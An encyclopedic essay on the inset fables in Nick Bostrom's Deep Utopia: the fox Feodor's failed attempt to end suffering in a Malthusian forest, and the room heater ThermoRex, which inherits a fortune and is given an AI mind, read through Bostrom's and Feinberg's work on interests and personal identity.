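# Feodor the Fox and the other fables in Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia

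## The book and the place of the stories in it

*Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* is a book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom about what people would live for if technology had solved all their practical problems. Ideapress Publishing of Washington, DC, published it in March 2024, and an audiobook followed in October. A large share of its 527 pages is fiction. Bostrom presents his philosophy as a week of lectures at an imaginary university, interspersed with self-contained stories, or inset fables, that the lecturer has assigned to his students. The longest consists of letters by Feodor, a fox who tries to end misery in the forest where he lives. Another is about a room heater that inherits a fortune.

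In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and ran it until it closed in April 2024. His bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) was about the danger that machines far more intelligent than people would escape human control. In *Deep Utopia* he supposes instead that people build such machines safely, govern them well and put their powers to good use. He then asks what would be left for anyone to do, and what could give a life meaning. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, he did not at first intend to write a whole book on this, but the question kept leading him to others.

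The lectures mostly leave out suffering. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom said that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might alone be reason enough to want such a future, but he set that aside to discuss the good things it could contain. On the Friday, the book's lecturer similarly explains that he says little about suffering because his subject is utopia, though reducing it should be among the most important aims in any real decision. This omission matters for the fables because Feodor's letters take up suffering.

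### The question and its vocabulary

Bostrom calls a future in which technology and good government have removed all practical problems a "solved world". People there may still not get everything they want. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom gave the example of two billionaires who each want to own the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. The loser would still be disappointed in a solved world, but getting a job would not help him, since machines would do any job better and more cheaply.

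A solved world depends on what Bostrom calls technological maturity, a set of capabilities that give a civilization a level of control over nature "close to the maximum that could be achieved in the fullness of time". The laws of physics still apply, so nobody travels faster than light. Technological maturity also doesn't guarantee good government. New inventions might make it easier or harder for people to cooperate, possibly depending on the order in which they arrive. A technologically mature civilization could still let its population grow until the average individual had only enough to survive and reproduce. This is called the Malthusian condition, after the economist Thomas Malthus. Bostrom discusses it in the first lecture, and Feodor's forest has the same problem.

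Bostrom also expects mature technology to make human nature fully malleable, so that people could alter their own moods, tastes and abilities at will. He calls this power "autopotency", and much of the argument depends on it.

The result would be a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Most of what people do now is a means to something else. They work to pay the rent and brush their teeth to keep them. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom compared these necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. He worries about what would happen to people once these necessities are gone.

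He separates a mild form of this worry from a severe one. In the mild form, shallow redundancy, machines make paid human work unnecessary. An accountant loses her job to a system that keeps the books better for less money, and in time nearly everyone else with a job is replaced too. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar prediction, that within a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. In the interview, Bostrom roughly estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then and have taken most of the gains as extra consumption. But throughout that period people could still earn more by working more. Under shallow redundancy they would still want more money but would have little opportunity to earn it.

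Bostrom thinks people could cope with that. His remedy is a leisure culture that would educate people for hobbies, sport, the arts, nature and conversation as schools now educate them for employment, according to Hammerton's review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (*Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, 2024).

Deep redundancy is the condition in which machines also take away the point of much leisure, learning and parenting, so these begin to fail as a remedy for the loss of work. Someone with no job might reasonably spend the morning at the gym, but in the scenario that Hammerton recounts, tiny robots could condition the body overnight, and the exercise would add nothing to that person's fitness. People also exercise because they enjoy it or feel calmer afterwards, but an autopotent person, who has full control of their own mind, could have the enjoyment or the calm directly. They might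 still want to run for the sake of running, though it is not clear how much of a life such wishes can fill. Learning has the same problem if an AI can edit new knowledge straight into the brain. So does parenting if machines would bring up children better, and in a very long life even a devoted parent would have most of the years left over.

The lecturer's defence has five parts. People in a solved world could feel enormous pleasure. They could attach that pleasure to something worth attending to, such as beauty or truth. They could pursue "autotelic" activities, which are done for their own sake, and they could adopt artificial purposes. Bostrom's example of the latter is golf, where players want the ball in the hole but have agreed to move it only with a club, and there would be no game without that restriction. Finally, people would remain entangled with one another through customs and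 relationships in which it matters who does a thing as well as whether it gets done.

Bostrom waits until the last day to ask whether all this would add up to a meaningful life. He starts with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, on which a meaningful life involves being oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. People in a post-instrumental world could no longer do that. Bostrom then offers his own theory, on which a purpose is the meaning of a person's life if and only if it is encompassing for that person, the person has strong reason to embrace it, and the reason comes from a context of justification outside the person's mundane existence. Someone could meet these conditions without being useful, by loving and appreciating what is good, and a solved world would offer plenty of opportunity for that. Hammerton grants that this is one plausible theory on which such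 lives are highly meaningful. But Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals or say how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a shortage of meaning.

### The lectures, the listeners and the assigned readings

In the book, an older, somewhat comic version of Nick Bostrom delivers these arguments. (The real Bostrom did stand-up comedy in London as a graduate student.) The Spectator Australia saw the book as both a demanding Oxford philosophy lecture and a parody of one. Students interrupt with questions, a blackout interferes, and the university's Dean keeps getting in the way. There are also handouts, including a five-page one with footnotes on the prospects for learning by brain editing.

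Each chapter is named after a day of the week, from Monday to Saturday. Three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, sneak into lectures they aren't enrolled in. They had been planning a trip to the hot springs, and they like to wind down at the public baths after the lectures. Their conversations open and close many of the chapters and cover the assigned readings as well as the lectures. At one point they discuss whether they might be characters in a book.

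The friends and the lecturer share one fictional world, in which the lecturer hands out texts that contain fictional worlds of their own. Feodor lives in one of these inner worlds and doesn't know of the lecturer, and the friends know Feodor only from the assigned reading.

"Feodor the Fox" appears four times in Bostrom's contents list, at or near the end of Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so readers get a batch of letters after each day's teaching. Monday's lecture is largely about economics: Keynes, the desire for more, automation, and the paradoxes of a Malthusian world. Tuesday's is about the limits of technology and the problem of getting people to coordinate. On Wednesday the lecturer uses shopping, exercise, learning and parenting as case studies on the way from shallow to deep redundancy. Thursday's lecture is mostly about boredom, including whether a life can be objectively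 boring even when the person living it never feels bored.

The heater story, "The Exaltation of ThermoRex", appears in one piece on Friday, after the lecturer has discussed pleasure, fulfilment, richness and purpose. Saturday has no assigned story. The lecturer speaks in the newly opened "FTX Theatre", a joke about the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Arena Magazine's *A solved world* describes how the crowd grows until it spills out of the door, and the Dean cancels the talk just before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life. The contents list makes the same joke by following the entry "The meaning of life is" with "Exit".

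The Dean may be partly inspired by Bostrom's own circumstances. The Future of Humanity Institute shut down a few weeks after the book came out. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter about Bostrom and the institute, reports that the institute's closing statement referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who said he had not read *Deep Utopia* too carefully, estimated that lectures make up about half of the book and stories of woodland creatures trying to build a utopia about a quarter. He gave the remaining quarter to the framing scenes and other vignettes, including the heater story. The book has 527 pages, so by his estimate the animal stories take up about 130, or a little over thirty for each of the four instalments. Bostrom lists awards for the book as both nonfiction and fiction, one from American Book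 Fest for cross-genre nonfiction and one from PenCraft for fiction, in the category "Intrigue".

### Bostrom's earlier fables

Bostrom had written fiction to make philosophical points long before *Deep Utopia*. On his website, he summarizes "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) as the tale of a vicious dragon that eats thousands of people every day, and of what the king, the people and an assembly of "dragonologists" do about it. The dragon stands for ageing and the deaths it causes. In a section headed "Moral" after the story, Bostrom argues that people have compelling reasons to fight ageing instead of accepting it.

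Three years later, Bostrom published *Letter from Utopia* (2008) in the journal *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology*. In it, a being from the far future tells present-day humans how good its life is. The letter has no separate moral and hardly needs one, since the being says near the start that it wants its readers to choose this life for themselves. The steps it recommends include conquering ageing and death, increasing intelligence and eliminating suffering.

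*Superintelligence* opens with an unfinished fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build their nests and set out to find an owl's egg. In Ough's retelling, a fretful one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle warns that they should first work out how to tame an owl, and the others do not listen. Bostrom does not state a moral, but he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers, and the chapters that follow are about controlling machines cleverer than their makers, so it is fairly clear that he agrees with Scronkfinkle.

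The stories in *Deep Utopia* come with much less explanation. Bostrom attaches no moral to the fox's letters or to the tale of the heater, and he dedicates nothing to Feodor. Readers who want another interpretation can turn to the conversation between Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, who were assigned the same texts.

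## The letters of Feodor the Fox

Feodor is a young fox who writes to his Uncle Pasternaught about the suffering in their forest and his attempts to do something about it. The animals live in a state of nature, before farming, but the writer Calum Chace notes in a review that Feodor writes like someone with an expensive education. Brian Clegg, in a review for the blog Popular Science Books, calls the letters "pseudo-ancient".

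### What happens in the forest

Distressed by the misery around him, Feodor seeks out Pignolius, a renowned pig, and asks him for a plan to fix the world. Pignolius is content in his mud bath and doesn't think such a plan exists. He argues that if anyone could have fixed the world, earlier generations would have done so, and that animals who try usually lose out to those who concentrate on surviving. According to the book-summary app Readsome, the two nevertheless agree to pool their resources and look for more knowledge.

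Pignolius becomes Feodor's friend and mentor. According to Chace, Feodor has a decent grasp of the scientific method and uses data and experiments, and the pair grope their way towards an agricultural revolution. Ginevra Davis writes in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that they decide to abolish all suffering in the forest. One of their allies concludes that his moral duty is to impregnate as many fertile females as possible. The attempt to abolish suffering fails.

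The reviewers say little about why the fox and the pig failed. Chace's account stops with the animals on their way to farming, Clegg skipped many of the letters, and Davis mentions the failure without giving a cause. A Goodreads reviewer, benny b., gives slightly more detail, writing that the fox and the pig were trying "to thwart malthus". This suggests that population growth was their main obstacle. The lecture just before the first batch of letters also discussed population growth, so it is reasonable to read the fable as a dramatization of the lecturer's Malthusian argument.

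### Why has nobody fixed the world already?

Pignolius's argument from earlier generations has three steps:

1. If animals could fix the world, some earlier generation would have done it.
2. Countless generations have come and gone, and the world is still full of misery.
3. So animals cannot fix the world.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the misery is clearly still there, but the claim that earlier animals would have ended it if they could is doubtful. It assumes that they wanted to, that they had the same means as Feodor, and that their solution would have lasted. Someone in 1750 could have used the same argument to conclude that people would never get rid of smallpox, which had been killing them for many centuries. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, and by 1980 the disease had been eradicated.

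Bostrom had written about a similar argument long before he invented Pignolius. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) pose what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge to anyone who proposes improving human beings with drugs or other technology: if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" The chapter is about human bodies, so applying its reasoning to a reformer in a forest is an interpretation.

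Bostrom and Sandberg take the challenge seriously. Evolution has produced brains far more complex than anything engineers have built, and even ordinary medicine, which only tries to repair the body, often does harm. They still think a would-be improver can sometimes answer the challenge, and they describe three kinds of answer.

Circumstances have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that burned more energy could have been dangerous. Where food is plentiful, many people would happily burn more calories in exchange for more mental energy. Feodor could say something similar about farming, since animals with a reliable food supply might be able to show kindness in ways that would have ruined their ancestors.

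Another answer is that people want different things from what evolution selects for. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, whether or not they make anyone happy. Bostrom and Sandberg compare the human improver to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could convert one into a crude device for collecting rain. The answer works well against someone who thinks the forest must be as good as it can be because evolution made it. It works less well against Pignolius, because his argument is about earlier animals, some of which presumably disliked misery as much as Feodor does.

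The remaining answer is that people have tools that evolution lacked. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution here, because evolution has often achieved by primitive means what engineers still can't. But it is probably Feodor's best reply. If earlier animals never collected data or ran experiments, their failure is weak evidence about what he could achieve by doing so. This answer also helps explain why Pignolius joins him. Someone who believes that every previous generation has failed should look for something those generations lacked, and new knowledge is an obvious candidate.

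### Do the generous always lose?

Pignolius's other argument is about competition. The Readsome summary gives only its outline, in which the wish to improve the world is "a self-correcting error". Spelled out, the argument needs roughly these steps:

1. An animal has only so much time and energy.
2. Whatever it spends on the general good, it can't spend on feeding itself and raising its young.
3. Animals that ignore the general good therefore leave more young.
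4. Young animals tend to take after their parents.
5. So, over the generations, animals that work for the general good become rarer.

Bostrom (2004) had the same worry about the human future in *The Future of Human Evolution*. People spend much of their lives on humour, love, games, art and conversation. These activities were compatible with reproductive success in the past, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they always will be. Perhaps the most successful competitors of the future will do nothing but "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Anyone who kept up a hobby would be slightly less efficient and gradually be outcompeted. If Feodor is like these hobbyists, helping the whole forest would put him at the same disadvantage.

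Bostrom also distinguishes two ways a group can lose ground. It can die out because its rivals take its resources, or it can keep its numbers but become a shrinking share of the total. To illustrate, suppose a forest has 10 reformers and 10 other animals, and in each generation the reformers replace themselves while the others double. After five generations, the 10 reformers live among 320 others and make up only 3% of the population. This need not hurt them if food is plentiful, but if the food supply is fixed, the others will eventually eat the reformers' share and the reformers will die out.

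The weakest step in Pignolius's argument is the claim that selfish animals always leave more young. A peacock's tail is a burden, but peahens favour it because only a fit peacock can carry it. Some burdensome displays among people likewise provide things that benefit a whole group. A fox who has enough to spare to help everybody may therefore attract mates and allies. Bostrom doubts that this effect will protect what people value in the far future, partly because advanced beings might reproduce without sex and have auditors check one another's qualities. Foxes can do neither, so the objection to Pignolius is stronger in the forest than in Bostrom's future.

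Selection can also be slow. Bostrom notes that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but few men do, because human desires evolved in earlier conditions and have not adapted to present ones. A wish to improve the world could similarly survive for a long time, even if it reduced the number of young an animal raised.

Pignolius's two arguments are in some tension. If competition keeps weeding out reformers, few animals in any generation will have seriously tried to fix the world, so it is less significant that none of them succeeded. Together, the arguments support a narrower warning that a reform relying on the generosity of some animals will probably wear off unless it also stops the selfish ones from outbreeding them.

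This may explain the ally's odd idea of duty. The review in Arena Magazine does not give his reasons, but an animal who accepted the argument from competition might decide that those who care about the forest should have more young than those who don't. However, all these young would need food.

### The Malthusian argument and the granary

In the lecturer's Malthusian argument, when a population has more food than it needs, more of its young survive and its numbers grow. The same land must then feed more individuals, so each gets less. Growth stops when hunger and disease kill as many as are born, a state called the Malthusian condition. A better way of producing food brings relief only until the population has grown so much that its members are as poor as before.

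Much of human history seems to have gone this way. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Ensorcelled by þe Devil of Malthus*, estimates that human technology was about six times as powerful in 1500 as in 3000 BC, yet the typical person was not much better off. A sixfold improvement all at once would have been more than enough to escape the trap. But technology advanced by only about 4% per century, and population growth could absorb gains that small.

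According to the Readsome summary of Bostrom's book, some improvements, such as better food storage, can make the average life worse. The numbers below are invented to show how this could happen.

Suppose each animal needs 1 unit of food a year to survive. The forest yields 100 units in a bad year and 300 in a good one, and good and bad years alternate. Without storage, the bad years limit the population to 100. Each animal gets 1 unit in a bad year and 3 in a good year, or 2 on average. Then the animals build a granary to save part of each good harvest, and at first everyone gets 2 units every year. But famine no longer limits their numbers, and the average yield of 200 units can keep 200 animals alive.

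| Stage | Animals | Food each in a bad year | Food each in a good year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No granary | 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Granary just built | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Population growing | 150 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Population at its limit | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The granary has ended both the famines and the good years. Average consumption has halved, and every animal now lives permanently at the edge of survival. Someone who cares about the total number of lives might still prefer the larger population, if such lives are worth living. But it would be a poor result for Feodor, who wants to end misery.

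Peace has a similar effect. When fighting kills some animals every year, the rest have more to eat, so if the fighting stops, numbers rise until hunger kills the animals that fighting would have killed. A fox and a pig who brought both peace and farming to their forest could make life much better for a few generations and then find that the misery had come back in another form. The reviews don't make clear whether this is how their project fails in the letters, but such a failure would follow from the lecturer's argument.

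Most people have escaped Malthusian poverty over the past two hundred years, becoming far richer even as their numbers grew. *The Future of Human Evolution* attributes the rise in average income to the economy growing faster than the population. This depends on people wanting fewer children than they could support and on human beings reproducing slowly, which could both change. Groups that want large families could become a bigger share of the population. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average. If present social and economic conditions stayed frozen, he writes, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated."

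How long "eventually" takes matters a great deal here. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux points out that the world's population has grown more or less continuously since farming began. Farmers were still bringing new land into cultivation when the industrial revolution changed the conditions of growth, so in his view the Malthusian long run is almost too long to matter. This is a good reason not to treat Malthus as a complete guide to the past, but it is less reassuring about a small forest with no new land, or about a civilization that expects to last for millions of years.

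### Why settling space does not solve the problem

A civilization that runs short of land could settle other planets. The Space Review's *Planetary demographics and space colonization* traces this idea to Otto Diederich Lütken, a Danish clergyman who mentioned it in 1758 as a way to relieve population pressure, 40 years before Malthus's essay on population.

A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually outgrows the space it can settle. Nothing can travel faster than light, so settlers who spread out in all directions can at best fill a sphere whose radius grows at a constant speed. The volume of that sphere grows as the cube of time, which in the long run is slower than the population's exponential growth.

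Suppose the population and the volume of settled space both start at 1. The radius grows by 1 unit a year, so after *t* years the volume is (1 + *t*)³. The population grows by 1% a year, so it reaches 1.01 to the power *t*. After 300 years, each person has about 1.4 million times as much room as at the start. From about then on, the population grows faster than the space, and after about 2,340 years the whole gain has disappeared. By year 3,000, each person has less than a three-hundredth of the original room.

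Faster ships would delay this date, but no constant speed of expansion would put it off forever. Population growth of 2% a year would bring it forward to about year 1,055.

Bostrom's future might not have even that long. He considers "uploads", human minds that run on computers and could reproduce by copying themselves. The copies would be adults immediately, and their numbers might double in days. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, cites an earlier essay in which Bostrom concluded that uploads free to copy themselves without limit would multiply faster than settlers could open up new territory.

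### Bostrom's remedy

If more food and more space only postpone the problem, the remaining option is to limit reproduction. Bostrom thinks the limits would have to apply to everyone, because a group that restrained itself while others did not would leave them more room and become a smaller share of the population. Pignolius makes the same argument from competition about generosity. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom also argues that a state that guaranteed every upload an income and let them all copy themselves without limit would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew.

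He therefore argues that global coordination might be the only solution. It would require what he calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which could but need not be a world government. A singleton could change the rules of the competition so that having the most offspring was no longer an advantage. This would also answer Pignolius, because generous animals would no longer lose out to those that put all their effort into breeding.

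*Deep Utopia* similarly concludes, according to Smith, that population control would have to be transnational. Smith also quotes a warning that some of the steps may have to come before technology "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them". In Goodreads notes on Bostrom's book, a reader called James sees nothing very special about the problem and compares it to an arms race. Everyone in an arms race would be better off if everyone held back, but arms races have often been hard to stop.

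The blogger Peter McCluskey is dissatisfied with how little the book offers here. In *Book review*, he asks whether the solution is to cooperate or to wait for Bostrom's next book, and why Bostrom brought up Malthus if readers can't guess whether there is a good answer. He complains that readers can't tell how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be, though he doesn't regard Malthus as a strong argument against utopia. Readers might reasonably want to know, for example, who would set the limits and what would happen to people who exceeded them.

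Bostrom has a partial defence. *New Book Summary*, from the website ToSummarise, explains that reaching utopia would require solving many problems of coordination and governance, but that the book is mainly about what comes afterwards. That is a fair limit for the lectures, but it is less helpful to Feodor, who lives before any of these problems are solved.

### The aliens who want to save the killers

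A footnote in *Deep Utopia*, which McCluskey quotes in *Book review*, bears more directly on suffering in nature. Bostrom imagines that an advanced civilization arrives on Earth and wants above all to preserve the ecosystem in its natural splendour. The visitors especially want to protect the predators, by which they mean psychopathic killers, fascist thugs and death squads. They think it would be a tragedy if a "monoculture" of healthy, happy and peaceful people replaced this diversity. Bostrom calls this attitude "appallingly callous".

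The aliens talk about people as conservationists often talk about wild animals. If their attitude is callous, Bostrom implies, there may be something callous about admiring an ecosystem in which animals live by hunting and killing one another. A murderer is responsible for his actions and a fox is not, which matters for deciding whom to blame but doesn't change how much the victim suffers. A better objection to the comparison is that wild predators, unlike death squads, keep the numbers of their prey in check.

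The Malthusian argument strengthens that objection. If someone removed only the predators from a forest, the prey would multiply until hunger stopped them, and many would starve instead of being eaten. Ending predation would reduce suffering only if something else limited births. Foxes hunt, so a plan to end all suffering in the forest would also have to change how Feodor gets his food, though neither Chace nor Davis mentions what he eats.

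## The room heater that inherited a fortune

Feodor wants to help animals whose needs are obvious, but he has very little to help them with. In "The Exaltation of ThermoRex", Bostrom reverses the problem. The trustees of a foundation have an enormous fortune to spend solely for the benefit of a portable electric heater, which doesn't want anything.

### What happens to ThermoRex

The story begins with the will of Heißerhof, "the country's leading industrialist" and something of a misanthrope. Jacob Williams quotes the opening in a Goodreads review of Bostrom's book. Heißerhof has left his wealth to a foundation that exists to benefit "a particular portable electric room heater", whose brand name is ThermoRex. He often used to say that it had done more for his welfare and comfort than any of his human companions. (*Heißer* is German for "hotter", and *rex* is Latin for "king".)

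The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest summary of the rest of the story in his *Book review*. He puts the fortune at hundreds of billions of dollars. The heater has no preferences, so the trustees spend many millions trying to work out what benefiting it could mean. Eventually they add an AI to the heater.

ThermoRex becomes conscious. Davis reports in Arena Magazine that it also learns to speak and becomes an international celebrity. The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) mentions "a number of adventures". ThermoRex's intelligence gradually grows far beyond any human's until the heater is, in Alexander's words, "maybe even divine". Even then, it does not intervene in human life.

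At the end, a character who seems to speak for Bostrom imagines that ThermoRex, soon after getting its AI, had refused further improvement and asked the trustees to disconnect the AI so that it could remain a heater. The character asks whether the trustees should have agreed.

### Can anyone benefit a heater?

The trustees' difficulty amounts to roughly this argument:

1. The trustees must use the fortune to benefit ThermoRex.
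2. Nobody can benefit a thing that has no interests.
3. An ordinary heater has no interests.
4. So the trustees must first give ThermoRex interests, which means giving it a mind.
5. The being that then has this mind is either ThermoRex or somebody new.
6. If it is somebody new, the trustees have spent Heißerhof's money on the wrong beneficiary.

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974) explains why mere things have no interests. He compares a custodian of the Taj Mahal, who protects the building for the sake of people who value it, with a trustee of money left to a dog or cat, who looks after the animal's own interests. A building has no wishes or aims, so it has no good of its own. In his will, Heißerhof asks his trustees to treat the heater like the dog, but it is more like the Taj Mahal. Feinberg was asking what sorts of beings can have rights,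 so applying his answer to ThermoRex is an interpretation.

People do say that a heater "needs" a new fuse, but Feinberg replies that the word has two senses. A car needs petrol to run, though an empty tank is no tragedy for the car, whereas a child who needs a good meal will suffer without it. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, makes a similar distinction. A clock needs winding only in the sense that it can't otherwise tell the time, while sentient beings literally have interests. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, an essay on Bostrom's website, gives the example of a little pyramid of pebbles. Someone who kicks it over may wrong the person who built it, but not the pyramid.

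If the trustees went by the heater's function alone, they would still face a conflict between using it and preserving it. Running ThermoRex every day would fulfil its function but wear out the heating element. Locking it in a vault would preserve it for centuries, but it would warm no one in that time. To choose, the trustees would have to ask what people want from a heater.

Feinberg's account is a little untidy. He includes latent tendencies and a direction of growth in his list of what mere things lack. Plants have both, yet he denies that they have interests, because he thinks a being can't desire anything without something like beliefs. Judged by the list alone, a heater with a thermostat might just count as having interests, since it tends towards a set temperature, but it fails the belief requirement. That requirement seems more plausible, since hardly anyone worries about frustrating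 a thermostat by opening a window in winter.

It is also somewhat unclear what Heißerhof was asking for. Feinberg thinks the living can owe it to the dead to carry out their wills, because some of a person's interests survive their death. The trustees may therefore have a duty to Heißerhof even while they can have none to his heater. But Heißerhof was grateful for a warm room, and he may only have wanted somebody to keep the heater clean and in repair. If so, the trustees went far beyond his instructions when they gave it a mind. Maintenance alone, though, would have left them with no use for nearly all of the money.

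### Is it still the same heater?

Feinberg's view of potential counts against the claim that ThermoRex had potential interests all along and the trustees merely brought them out. He accepts that people can protect interests that don't exist yet, as the law does when it holds property for an unborn child. But he warns that, in a loose enough sense, anything is potentially almost anything else. Orange powder could become a building block if someone added cement, but he would not call it a potential building block, because the cement is the crucial ingredient. The AI is likewise the crucial addition to ThermoRex, and the trustees could as easily have added it to a toaster.

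Bostrom's 2008 essay is about people, but it offers a more detailed test. He imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who admits that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. If someone gradually turned Bloggs into Haydn, Bloggs would lose his memories, goals and personality. He might well cease to exist, in which case the change would be bad for him however good Haydn's life was.

Bostrom thinks people could avoid this fate while becoming posthuman, which means gaining a far greater capacity for health, thought or emotion than any human has today. He lists seven conditions under which a person would most clearly survive the change. The table applies them to the moment when the heater first gets a mind.

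| Condition | ThermoRex's first upgrade |
|---|---|
| New capacities don't replace old ones | Met, if it can still heat a room |
| The change is gradual | Doubtful, since it goes from no mind to some mind |
| The subject freely and competently chooses each step | Not met, since a heater can't choose |
| The subject can still use the old capacities at times | Met, if it can still heat a room |
| The subject keeps its memories and many basic desires | It has none to keep |
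| The subject keeps many of its relationships | It has none, except as a possession |
| The change fits the subject's life story and self-conception | It has no self-conception |

The heater does well only on the conditions about capacities. The others are about preserving a self, and the heater has none before the upgrade. It therefore seems more accurate to say that the trustees created somebody new inside the old casing.

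The later upgrades are different because ThermoRex, once it can remember and speak, can agree to each change and might meet all seven conditions. Bostrom points out that a baby changes enormously in growing up, yet nobody thinks this is bad for the baby. He sees no reason to hold technological change to a stricter standard. But in his notes on the book, the Goodreads reader James suggests that more of a person's identity might survive if the changes felt gradual, so people would have to weigh this against the advantages of improving quickly.

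A lawyer might reply that the will names an object that still exists. But the trustees could move the AI to a data centre and put the empty heater back on its shelf. If the money then followed the AI, the heater was not really the beneficiary. Otherwise, the trustees would again be managing a fortune for an ordinary room heater.

Human beings may face some of this problem too. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that the usual reasons for thinking a person could become posthuman treat personal identity as only a matter of psychological or physical patterns, while the usual reasons for wanting to become posthuman depend on a more intuitive view, on which it matters that the person themselves survives. If that is right, supporters of radical enhancement need conflicting views of identity to show that it is both possible and desirable. The comparison with growing up helps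 Bostrom somewhat, because any view strict enough to rule out surviving enhancement might also rule out surviving childhood.

The trustees can probably claim a partial success. Giving ThermoRex a mind did not make it better off, since it had no well-being before then to improve, but anything they did for it afterwards could benefit it in the ordinary way. Heißerhof might still have objected that he left his money to a heater because it was not a person.

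### What if the heater had refused?

If ThermoRex had asked the trustees to disconnect its AI, they would have had the thing they had spent millions looking for, a preference of the heater's own. They could hardly ignore it and still claim to be acting for the heater's benefit. The request would count even though the heater could not appreciate having it granted once the AI was disconnected. Feinberg allows that people can leave instructions about what should happen to their bodies if they permanently lose their minds, and that these wishes can still have a claim on others when that happens.

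On the other hand, the request would come from the new mind, not from the old appliance, which never minded what happened to it. The new mind would also know very little about what it was turning down. Bostrom tells of a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the mountain and sees plains, forests and the sea. Even before anyone explores the land, the tribe can reasonably expect some of it to be valuable. Bostrom uses this analogy to argue that some posthuman lives are probably very good, and the trustees could make the same argument to ThermoRex.

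Being a heater is not in itself a reason to remain one. Bostrom argues that a farmer ought to tend her crops while she is acting as a farmer, but that this has no bearing on whether she should stay in farming. Similarly, a person who needs sleep has a reason to go to bed, but that need is not a reason to refuse a change that would make sleep unnecessary.

Bostrom allows exceptions. Suppose Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that he would never act against her most central wishes, and one of these is that he not become posthuman. Becoming posthuman could then be bad for him overall, even if it made him healthier and cleverer. A firm and well-considered wish of his own might have the same effect. The trustees would therefore need to know whether ThermoRex's refusal was well considered. It would be sensible for them to explain the alternatives, wait, and ask again, provided they didn't adjust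 its software to get a different answer.

### Who decides what is good for a being that can be remade?

Hammerton quotes Bostrom's description of his subject as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions reveal what human values are made of. ThermoRex is an extreme case. People in a solved world could change their desires at will, so they would have much the same power over themselves as the trustees have over the heater.

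Anyone who gives a heater a mind also has to decide what it will want. The trustees could build one that wanted only to be plugged in, and satisfy it for the price of the electricity. With so much money to spend, they might prefer a "super-beneficiary", which *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* defines as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Either heater might be sincerely grateful, but its gratitude would be poor evidence that the trustees had chosen well, since they could have designed it to be grateful whatever they did. People who could rewrite their own tastes would have the same difficulty, because they could make themselves approve of whatever they became.

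Going by what people want beforehand is also difficult. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older. Later in the same survey, 64% said living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. A machine instructed to give these people what they wanted would have to choose which answer to use.

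One response is to ask what people would want if they understood the matter better. Bostrom discusses a theory on which something is valuable for a person if and only if that person would value it if they were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related standard for powerful AI systems, "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV): acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought more.

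James writes in his notes on Bostrom's book that the heater story feels like an even stronger version of the "CEV of a sheep" problem. He doesn't explain the comparison, but the difficulty is presumably that a sheep able to understand philosophy would no longer be much like a sheep. Whoever worked out its wishes would have to decide how to enlarge its mind, and different enlargements might lead to different wishes. The heater is a harder case because it has no wishes to start from, not even a sheep's liking for grass or fear of dogs, so whatever it ended up wanting would depend on what the trustees put in.

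The method is more promising for human beings than for sheep, because human beings have far more to start from. It becomes less promising as the imagined improvements get larger. A person's opinion after a week of careful thought is recognizably their own, but it is harder to say this of the opinion they would hold with a mind a million times more powerful.

If each person decides for themselves, no trustees are needed, but Bostrom finds even ordinary self-government alarming. In a passage that the Goodreads reviewer benny b. quotes, he tells his readers that they have "dictatorial powers" over an entire human life, their own. He guesses that the average adult should perhaps be responsible for about one year of human life. Someone who could also choose their own future desires would be responsible for even more.

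Alexander raises cases of this kind without connecting them to the heater. He asks whether people who regretted learning the truth about God could have the knowledge erased and their IQ set back to 100 so that they could live by faith again, which would be much like the heater's request. He also imagines a climber who chooses to climb Everest in a zone without rescue technology, falls into a crevasse and shouts that they have changed their mind. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but he isn't sure whether the law should let people climb without one.

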